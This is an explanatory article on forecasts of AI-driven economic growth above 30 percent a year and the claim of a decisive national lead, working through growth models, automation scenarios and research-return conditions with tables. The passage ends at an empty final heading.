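# AI-driven economic growth above 30 percent a year and the claim of a decisive national lead

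## The claim, the steps it rests on, and the terms it uses

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means growth of world output above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Some forecasters, investors and AI company staff expect advanced AI to bring growth that fast. Others in the industry expect 10 or 20 percent, which would still exceed anything the richest countries have sustained. Economists generally expect growth much closer to the present trend. Some of those who expect faster growth also claim that the first country to have such AI would gain a lead in wealth and arms that no rival could close. People often make the two claims together, but evidence for fast growth does not support the claim of a lasting lead.

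### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made both parts of the claim, explosive growth and a decisive national lead, in strong form in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). AGI here means AI that can do practically all the work humans can do. The first AGIs Aschenbrenner describes don't meet that definition, because they can do cognitive work at a computer but not yet physical tasks.

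In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that explosive growth would begin with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do the job of an AI researcher, which he thought plausible by the end of 2027, developers could run perhaps 100 million of them and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Superintelligence would solve robotics, and robots would remove the shortage of workers that keeps today's factories from building ever more factories. He expects growth of "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year", though he grants that regulation and social resistance could hold down GDP growth for a while. He argues that the rate follows from economists' own growth models, so its reliability depends on the assumptions in those models.

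The second half of the claim comes from *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner writes that within at most a decade, the GDP of the leaders "would trounce those behind". He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the technology gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. If AI progress accelerates sharply enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough. His record since 2024 is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

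Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given various lower figures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* reports that at Davos he called growth of 5 to 10 percent possible alongside 10 percent unemployment. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* attributes 10 to 15 percent to him. According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, his January 2026 essay treats a sustained 10 to 20 percent as plausible, and Summify's summary of one of his interviews has him giving the same range and rejecting 300 percent. He has also mentioned 50 percent, but as part of a worry about who shares in growth, not as a rate for the world. Chiang's *Read With Me* records his concern that some 10 million people, mostly in Silicon Valley, might form an economy growing at that rate and cut off from everyone else.

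Anthropic published three scenarios in September 2026. In the fastest, AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own and GDP grows by 15 percent a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The company offers the scenarios to illustrate where different assumptions lead, so the 15 percent is not a forecast.

In a post that Elon Musk endorsed, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to include "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s. OODA Loop interprets this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling would take, and three doublings in a decade would require only 23 percent a year. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more explicit. It gives a probability of about 60 percent to growth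 well above 10 percent, and perhaps above 100 percent.

In contrast to all of these, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year (Potlogea and Ho, *AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025). *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists higher estimates from other economists, including 1.5 extra points a year from economists at Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the full range of published forecasts at 0.1 to 30 extra points.

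A large survey suggests that economists' doubts about the technology do not explain this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists surveyed expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but still expect GDP to stay close to its historical trend. They give a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. Asked to assume this scenario, respondents put growth at 3.5 percent a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). AI in that scenario surpasses people at many tasks, which is less than Aschenbrenner assumes. Even so, much of the dispute is about what very capable AI would do to output, so better forecasts of AI progress alone will not settle it.

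### Where the ideas come from

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* recounts. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The economist Robin Hanson added machine labour to a growth model in 2001. He had also described economic history as a series of growth modes, each far faster than the last. In his table, which Aschenbrenner reprints, world output doubled every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under modern industry.

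The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the political outcome a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* A country can be richer than its rivals, or years ahead in AI, and still be far from having such an advantage. A first-mover advantage is a weaker, temporary lead in AI capability, use or infrastructure. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

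The 30 percent threshold comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year. Davidson examined whether this could occur by 2100 and judged it plausible but far from certain. He also considered stagnation plausible. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already defined "transformative AI" by growth of 20 to 30 percent, about ten times the current rate. The 30 percent threshold is a convention, and an economy doesn't change in any special way when it crosses it. Writers also use "explosive growth" loosely. Ojha, for example, applies it to Amodei's 10 to 20 percent, which Davidson's definition excludes.

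### What the growth rates mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. Output can grow because people make more things or better ones, and Open Philanthropy notes that past growth has involved both.

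An economy growing at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction (0.03 for 3 percent).

| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Who or what it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 | The world economy recently |
| 7% | 10.2 | 2.0 | China, Japan and South Korea while catching up |
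| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | Lower end of Amodei's 10–20% range |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Anthropic's fastest scenario |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 | Upper end of Amodei's 10–20% range |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | Davidson's threshold; Aschenbrenner's lower figure |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 | One reading of Douglas |

Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time at 3 percent growth, but at 30 percent it gives 2.3 years, which is too short. A similar error may explain why Fortune says the economy would double every four and a half years at 15 percent, when yearly compounding gives five. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that at 7 percent growth, people who become parents at 30 could expect their children to grow up about eight times richer than they are. Thirty years of growth at 30 percent would multiply output about 2,600 times.

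At such rates, real GDP growth becomes hard to define. The economist Phil Trammell writes in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP "is not a quantity". Suppose an economy produces 90 haircuts and 10 units of computing, each priced at $1. The next year it produces 90 haircuts and 1,000 units of computing, and the price of computing has fallen to one cent. At the first year's prices, output has risen from $100 to $1,090, almost elevenfold. At the second year's prices, it has risen from $90.10 to $100, or 11 percent. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two results, which here gives growth of about three and a half times. When one sector grows much faster than the rest and its prices collapse, a forecast of "30 percent growth" means little unless the forecaster says how the index weights that sector.

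A higher level of output, a higher growth rate and a rising growth rate are also easily confused. Suppose an economy of 100 would grow by 3 percent a year without AI. If AI makes it 20 percent more productive over ten years and then adds nothing more, output reaches 161 instead of 134, and growth returns to 3 percent. If AI instead raises growth to 5 percent permanently, output after ten years is 163. A decade of data would not be enough to tell the two cases apart, but after fifty years output is about 530 in the first and about 1,150 in the second.

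Superexponential growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. If the first doubling of output takes 16 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the growth rate passes 40 percent a year by the fourth doubling, and output would reach infinity in year 32. No real economy can do that, so something outside the model has to stop the process.

Aschenbrenner draws on the same distinction. He says his argument does not need acceleration that sustains itself forever, because a one-time gain can be large enough to raise growth for decades. That is correct as economics. It also means that a forecast of 30 percent growth should include a duration, because three years at that rate multiply output by 2.2 and ten years multiply it by almost 14.

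### The production function

Economists split growth into its causes with a production function, a formula that links what goes into an economy to what comes out. The most common one is

Y = K^a (A L)^(1−a)

- Y is output, meaning GDP or GWP.
- K is capital: machines, buildings, computer chips.
- L is labour, the number of workers or hours worked.
- A is the level of technology, which makes each worker count for more.
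- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital. One third is a usual choice for a modern economy.

If a is one third, doubling K while A and L stay fixed raises output by only 26 percent. Each further doubling adds another 26 percent, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Davidson explains that with a fixed number of workers and fixed technology, everyone is eventually fully occupied running the existing machines. Doubling both K and L doubles output.

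For small changes, the growth rate of output is a times the growth rate of capital, plus (1 − a) times the combined growth of technology and labour. If capital grows by 3 percent, technology by 2 and the workforce by 1, output grows by 3 percent. If investors push capital growth up to 6 percent, output growth rises only to 4 percent, and only temporarily, because capital is then growing faster than the income that pays for it. In the long run, output in this formula grows only as fast as technology and labour together. To hold growth at 30 percent while the workforce grows by 1 percent, technology would have to improve by about 29 percent every year. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on labour (L), because if AI systems and robots can do workers' jobs, the economy can build labour the way it now builds machines.

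Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of capital and labour. Its growth is the part of output growth that more machines and more workers do not explain. In this formula TFP equals A^(1−a), so when A grows by 1.5 percent a year, TFP grows by 1 percent. A forecast of "productivity growth" may refer to either A or TFP, so comparing two forecasts requires checking which one each uses.

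### Five questions that can fail separately

The strong claim requires a yes to each of five questions.

1. Does AI raise growth that much? Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner part here, at the first step.
2. Can output grow that fast even if some tasks stay slow? If AI takes over 70 percent of a job, the other 30 percent soon sets the pace. Aschenbrenner accepts this for the economy as a whole, where people may go on getting haircuts as before. He exempts AI research, which he expects AI to automate completely.
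3. Does one country grow faster than the rest? Let country A produce 120 and country B 100, and let both grow by 30 percent for ten years. They end at about 1,654 and 1,379. Each is almost 14 times richer, and A is still 1.2 times the size of B. Explosive growth everywhere gives nobody a relative lead. The reverse case matters as much: if a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 percent while the others stay at 3, GWP grows by under 10 percent that year. The world misses Davidson's threshold while one country pulls away.
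4. Does the gap last? Aschenbrenner himself supplies a reason for doubt. He considered security at American laboratories so weak in 2024 that China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished AI systems, and match American capabilities.
5. Does the gap give power over others? Forethought examines whether a leader could outgrow the world without attacking anyone, and sets aside whether rivals would use force to stop it. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example bears on military technology more than on wealth: Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition, barely equal in numbers, beat it in a ground war of 100 hours.

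If each step has a 70 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 17 percent chance. That figure covers only the economic route to dominance. Aschenbrenner also describes a direct route, in which an early superintelligence disables a rival's forces by hacking before any growth shows up in GDP. That route would still be possible if the answer to the first two questions were no, but the case for it would then depend on the military evidence alone.

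## Estimating growth when machines can do human work

### Why extra machines earn less and less

When the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the last. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts American capital in 2019 at about $70 trillion and GDP at about $20 trillion, or 29 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital. With the usual exponent of one third on capital, an extra dollar of capital without an extra worker adds only about 9.5 cents a year. If the capital stock doubled and the workforce stayed the same, the next dollar would add only 6 cents, and replacing worn-out machines and buildings would use up most of that.

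In the developed world, growth has instead depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. It has run at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a review of economists' models. The shortage of workers also explains why people invest so little. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026).

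### When the machine is the worker

Suppose a machine can do everything a worker does, and the economy can build it like any other machine. Four quantities then determine growth:

- K is the value of all machines, in dollars.
- B is the yearly output per dollar of machine.
- s is the share of output that goes into new machines.
- d is the share of the machine stock that wears out each year.

Output is BK. New machines worth sBK arrive each year and machines worth dK wear out, so the stock grows by sBK − dK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

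g = sB − d

Output is B times the stock of machines, so the two grow at the same rate. The rate doesn't fall as machines accumulate, because each new machine also adds labour. Trammell and Korinek use the same equation with different letters and interpret B as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

If a machine costs $50,000 and yields $100,000 of output a year after the cost of materials and power, B is 2. If the economy invests 20 percent of output and 10 percent of machines wear out each year, growth is 0.20 × 2 − 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 percent a year, without further improvement in technology.

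Today's capital is much less productive than that machine, with B at about one third. The same formula then gives growth of 0.20 × 0.33 − 0.10, or minus 3 percent, because machines wear out faster than the economy replaces them. Ten percent is a high rate of wear for a stock that includes buildings, but even at a 5 percent rate, growth is under 2 percent. At that lower rate, an economy that invested all its output would still grow by only 28 percent. Full automation therefore gives 30 percent growth only if the machines also produce far more per dollar than today's capital does.

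The number that decides the matter is how fast a machine pays for itself, which is 1/B years. In the example it takes six months. For American capital as a whole it takes more than three years. The payback time that 30 percent growth requires depends on how much people invest:

| Share of output invested | Longest payback time that allows 30% growth (10% of machines wear out a year) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months |
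| 40% | 12 months |
| 60% | 18 months |
| 100% | 30 months |

The cost in this calculation has to include everything the machine needs to work. If the $50,000 machine also needs $100,000 of floor space, tools and power supply, B falls from 2 to 0.67 and growth falls from 30 percent to about 3 percent. Leaving out this other capital is a common error. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. That figure is useful to an owner who already has the factory, but an economy also has to build the factory, the steelworks and the power station. Binder uses a different method to estimate the payback time for an economy.

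### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three ways in which AI could produce explosive growth: a fast-growing AI workforce, increasing returns to scale, and a one-time jump in output from rapid automation. The first is closest to the formula above. Their model has two kinds of capital, AI workers and everything else, and holds technology fixed. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

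c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does the work of one person, and s is again the share of output invested. At s = 20 percent, the limit on c is about $15,000. That matches their rough estimate of the actual cost, which combines 2023 chip prices with a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Western countries have invested a fifth of their output in the past, so Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible even without better technology.

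However, they use c both for the cost of building an AI worker and for the cost of running one. Their growth equation needs a building cost, but their $15,000 is a yearly cost, calculated by spreading the price of a chip and its electricity over three years. On their figures for a $30,000 chip, the hardware for one human-equivalent worker costs about $19,000, or $37,500 with three years of electricity. The formula then requires an investment share of 23 or 38 percent, respectively.

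They also leave out wear on capital. If 30 percent of the capital wore out each year, which is plausible for chips, they calculate that the economy would have to invest 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. In an appendix, they find that delays of a few years between saving money and having a working machine would cut growth to roughly 60 percent of the calculated rate. That would turn 30 percent growth into about 18 percent, though they think the effect is small enough to ignore.

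The cost of computing is even less certain. If matching a brain takes ten times as many operations, c rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices had been halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace the decline would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

The most serious problem is physical capital. In the model, 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers and 30 percent into buildings, tools and other ordinary capital. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, ordinary capital gets 6 percent of output. If the stock of ordinary capital grows by 30 percent a year, it is then worth only 20 cents per dollar of yearly output, compared with $3.50 in the American economy. This is possible in the model because its production function lets abundant AI workers substitute for missing factories. If a dollar of output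 still required $3.50 of ordinary capital, growth of 30 percent would mean investing 105 percent of output in ordinary capital alone. The $15,000 threshold is therefore best read as a condition on the price of machine labour, not as evidence that the rest of the economy could grow as fast.

### Cheaper computers and shared ideas

Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reaches a similar growth rate by a different method. It assumes that computer prices halve every two years, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and the population grows by 1.5 percent a year. The exponents in its production function are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.50 for all other capital. Before machines can replace people, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once they can, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, and growth rises to 45 percent, with output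 doubling every 18 months. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise Hanson's result as about 40 percent, but his paper gives 45. This is an instantaneous rate, equivalent to growth of 57 percent over a full year.

His formula makes it easy to see where the acceleration comes from. After automation, growth is

(technology growth + 0.27 × rate of decline in computer prices) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27)

If computer prices halve every two years, their rate of decline is 34.7 percent a year, and annual growth is (1 + 9.4) / 0.23 = 45 percent. If computer prices stopped falling, growth would be 1 / 0.23, or 4.3 percent, which happens to equal the rate before automation. Hanson deliberately assumed diminishing returns to all inputs combined, so fast growth in his model requires machines to keep getting cheaper, not just more numerous. His 45 percent estimate therefore depends on computer prices continuing to halve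 every two years while the economy doubles every 18 months.

He also assumes that nothing wears out and that new capital is ready for use at once, which raises the estimate, and he fixes the pace of technological progress, which lowers it. When he instead lets technology improve with production experience, the results become extremely sensitive to the human labour exponent. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate. The model can show that acceleration is possible, but it is too sensitive to give a reliable estimate of the growth rate.

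Technology that improves as the economy grows is also the basis of increasing returns, another of Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* illustrates this with the chain rule in calculus, which any number of people can use at once, unlike a building, where each person has less space as more people use it. Copying every factory along with its workers would double output, and the researchers among the new workers would raise it further by making discoveries that every factory can use. This effect stays weak while the supply of human workers limits the economy, but once the economy can build workers, each round of growth makes the next one faster.

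Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how strong the effect must be for growth to accelerate. They use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a quarter, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Growth then accelerates if the exponent on all machines together, including AI workers, is above 0.68. Simple copying would give an exponent of 1, well above that threshold.

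Trammell and Korinek reach different conclusions about automating production and automating research. Automating production alone raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. If technology also improves the machines, growth accelerates; for example, the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second. Automating research alone may not raise growth dramatically. If research returns are close to the estimate above and production still needs people, long-run growth in technology rises only from a third of population growth to a half, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year when the population grows by 1 percent. There could still be a temporary burst of progress, and automated researchers could bring forward the automation of production. Other estimates of research returns would allow faster growth.

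Trammell and Korinek also show how much a small fixed input can limit growth. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of world income. If their share were exactly 5 percent and all other inputs were automated, long-run growth would be 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times when only ordinary capital can accumulate. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 1.5 to 20 percent, which is still short of explosive growth.

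### A jump that looks like a trend

Rapid automation could also push growth above 30 percent a year temporarily. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, AI automates 90 percent of tasks and can supply unlimited work on them, while people move to the remaining 10 percent. Output rises 100-fold, even though the human tasks limit it. Economists call such a one-time gain a level effect.

The annual growth rate depends on how long the transition takes. A 100-fold rise in output means growth of 58 percent a year if it takes ten years, 26 percent if it takes twenty, and less than 10 percent if it takes fifty. At 30 percent a year, the economy would complete the rise in about seventeen and a half years. A forecaster who projects the peak rate from such a period forward mistakes a one-time rise for lasting growth.

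The size of the jump is also doubtful. If AI can supply only nine times as much labour as people do, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation, and growth of 30 percent a year would reach that limit in less than nine years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this driver less robust than the other two. After weighing all three against nine counterarguments, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

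### Simulating investment and automation together

The calculations so far treat the share of output invested, and usually the extent of automation, as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy and lets both change over time. The first part of the model turns spending on chips and research into computing power, the second turns computing power into automated tasks and AI workers, and the third calculates total output. Some of that output is reinvested in AI. Expanding capital quickly costs extra, so the stock of chips or factories cannot increase suddenly.

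*GATE* simulates an ideal planner who chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, rather than companies competing under real laws and market conditions. Its results are therefore closer to an estimate of what investment would be worthwhile than to a prediction of what investors will do.

Potlogea and Ho report that growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and reaches 30 percent when roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks are automated. The model's default settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, and they consider this timing implausible. Epoch AI therefore added optional settings that make investors uncertain, reduce the incentive to invest in research, and prevent displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around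 full automation.

The investment results are harder to accept. The planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, which is 24 percent of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. Allowing for uncertain investors and weaker research incentives reduces the figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they admit that they cannot fully explain the gap. Overstated returns to AI investment would also produce a large gap, and the same returns drive the model's growth results.

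Sceptics criticised *GATE* for leaving out the slow spread of new technology through the economy, the market power of AI companies, and the robots that manual work would require. Some AI researchers thought it too conservative because it leaves out productivity growth outside AI and does not allow software to improve itself very rapidly. The missing robots matter most here. *GATE* includes ordinary capital but assumes that automating a manual task takes only more computing power, so it cannot be used to estimate how fast the physical side of the economy could expand.

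### How fast factories and robots could copy themselves

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and technology otherwise stayed the same. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), combines government input-output data, which record what each American industry buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they produced. Each row of the table adds one constraint to those above it. The table converts Binder's continuous rates to growth over a full year.

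| Constraint added | Growth, today's operating hours | Doubling time | Growth, plants running day and night | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 84% | 1.1 years | 134% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 1.2 years | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 67% | 1.4 years | 101% | 1.0 years |
| Building and delivery take time | 57% | 1.5 years | 80% | 1.2 years |
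| People consume part of output | 26% | 3.0 years | 38% | 2.2 years |

Robots and chips make little difference, and consumption makes the most. At today's operating hours, consumption takes growth below the 30 percent threshold.

These rates are far higher than today's ratio of output to capital would allow, mainly because the economy in the calculation shifts production toward the goods it needs to expand. Machinery rises from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to almost 20 percent, while consumer goods and services shrink.

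In the formula g = sB − d, growth depends heavily on s, the share of output reinvested. Binder's second row, at today's operating hours, gives a continuous growth rate of 0.56 a year with everything reinvested. If 10 percent of capital wears out each year, B is about 0.66, and the whole chain of mines, mills and factories produces output equal to its own value in about 18 months, compared with six weeks for the robot alone. With the same B, an economy would grow by about 3 percent a year if it invested 20 percent of its output, and by about 16 percent if it invested 40 percent. Growth of 30 percent requires investing about 60 percent.

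Binder expects people to invest far more than they do now, because extra machines would no longer stand idle for lack of workers and because countries and companies that consumed their output would fall behind those that reinvested it. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns behaviour, which the input-output tables cannot confirm. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, makes the related objection that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

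At the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who set the 30 percent threshold, estimated a similar doubling time. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. Very small machines that build at the molecular scale might come later and multiply even faster. Binder cites this estimate and Hanson's as consistent with his own. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three estimates assume full automation and Hanson's depends on falling computer prices.

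Binder's figures could be too low because they assume production methods designed around expensive human labour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that factories without people could leave out the equipment and services that exist only for workers. Energy could slow growth. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An economy running entirely on solar or nuclear electricity would double in about a year and a half, compared with less than eleven months for one using fossil fuels under the same conditions. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck but still expects fairly fast growth.

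All these doubling times refer to physical output, which Binder does not convert into GDP. Once prices collapse, official statistics could show much slower growth even if the quantity of machines and steel doubles every year.

An economy also could not start doubling every year as soon as AGI arrived. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gear units in robot joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That is some 30 times present output, but production cannot rise far above its current trend until new factories open. In Binder's simulation of the build-out, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. A forecast of AGI in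 2030 and yearly doubling from 2031 leaves out the time this build-out would take.

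## Estimating growth when machines also do research

Binder's growth rates assume that technology stays fixed. If machines also do research, growth could keep speeding up, or it could fade because most fields need more effort for each further gain. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that the intelligence explosion Good predicted would happen only if the returns to research are high enough, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recount in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

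### One equation for self-improvement

Let S be the capability of a machine that improves itself, and suppose that it grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−b)

dS/dt is the amount of capability gained per year. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−b). b measures how much harder progress gets as S rises, after allowing for the help of the better machine. If b is above zero, the growth rate falls as S rises. If b is zero, the rate stays constant. If b is below zero, the rate keeps rising and S reaches infinity at a finite date.

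The equation implies that each doubling takes 2^b times as long as the one before. In the table, S starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 percent a year.

| b | First, second and third doubling (years) | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 2.00, 4.00 | Growth slows quickly; S gains the same amount each year |
| 0.2 | 0.74, 0.85, 0.98 | Growth slows gradually |
| 0 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | Growth stays at the same rate |
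| −0.2 | 0.65, 0.56, 0.49 | S reaches infinity in year 5 |
| −1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | S reaches infinity in year 1 |

A few years of data could hardly distinguish between the middle three rows. At b = 0.2, S still grows 32-fold in five years, even though its growth rate falls from 100 to 50 percent. Very fast progress is therefore weak evidence that b is below zero. An analyst would need to know whether each doubling of S takes less time than the last, and whether that would still be true if spending on people and chips stopped rising.

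### How fast research gets harder

The b in this equation combines diminishing returns to research with an opposing force, the growth of AI research labour as software improves. To separate them, let R be research effort and write dS/dt = R × S^(1−b_S), where b_S covers only diminishing returns. If a fixed number of people do all the research, b equals b_S. If AI instead does a share f_S of the research tasks, and the supply of AI labour rises in proportion to S, research effort grows as S^(f_S) and the exponent on S becomes 1 − b_S + f_S. The b of the first equation is therefore b_S − f_S, and software improvement accelerates by itself only if f_S is larger than b_S.

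*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses b values of about 1 for AI software, 0.2 for computer hardware and 3.1 for technology in the economy as a whole. Its figures for the returns to research come from a study of several industries by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues and a study of language-model algorithms by Anson Ho and colleagues.

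| Field | b | Effort needed for the same percentage gain once technology has doubled | Eventual effect of doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | Technology improves 32-fold |
| AI software | about 1 | 2 times as much | Technology improves 2-fold |
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much | Technology improves by a quarter |

The last row matches Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, since their exponent of 0.32 is 1/3.1. Hardware is unusual because chips improved very rapidly for decades while research effort rose much more slowly. With b_S at about 1, even complete automation of software research gives b = 0, the threshold at which growth is steady and exponential.

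### The condition for explosive growth

Software research does not happen in isolation. Better software also helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI workers, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues put these links into one growth model and derive the condition under which growth accelerates:

f_Y + f_S/b_S + f_H/b_H + f_A/((1−a) b_A) > 1

- f_Y is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
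- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares that it does in software research, hardware research and all other research.
- b_S, b_H and b_A measure diminishing returns in the same three research fields.
- a is capital's share of income, about one third, so 1 − a is labour's share.

In this condition A means total factor productivity, whereas the earlier production function used the letter for technology that multiplies labour.

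Each term traces one path by which AI workers lead to more AI workers. Their number rises if software makes each chip do more work, if hardware research gets more computing from each dollar, or if higher output pays for more chips. Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent while the number of people stays the same:

1. Effort in software research rises by f_S percent, which eventually improves software by f_S/b_S percent.
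2. Effort in hardware research rises by f_H percent, which improves hardware by f_H/b_H percent.
3. Other research raises productivity by f_A/b_A percent. Output rises by 1/(1−a) times as much, because the extra income also pays for more buildings and machines.
4. AI workers in ordinary production raise output by f_Y percent, once investment in buildings and machines has caught up.

The four effects together determine how much the AI workforce grows in the next round. If they add up to more than 1 percent, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates, while below 1 percent the rounds shrink and the effect fades. Under this condition, with the b values above, one point of automation in hardware research counts five times as much as one point in ordinary production, although Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in their column.

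| Share of tasks that AI does | Goods | Software research | Hardware research | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% in every field | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 16.7% in software and hardware research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% in hardware research only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% in software research only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

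About 13 percent automation everywhere is therefore enough to reach the threshold, and growth rises steeply as automation approaches that level. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks would double long-run growth. By the same arithmetic, automating 12 percent would raise growth to more than eight times its starting rate, if the numbers of workers and researchers grow equally fast.

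The last row is the case that Davidson and colleagues simulate, with settings based on recent trends in AI progress. AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Automating 5 percent of hardware research adds 0.25 to the total, which is most of the margin above the threshold. Without the 5 percent automation outside software research, the scenario sits exactly on the threshold, a fact that the common summary "automate AI research and the economy explodes" leaves out.

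### Whether growth explodes, and when

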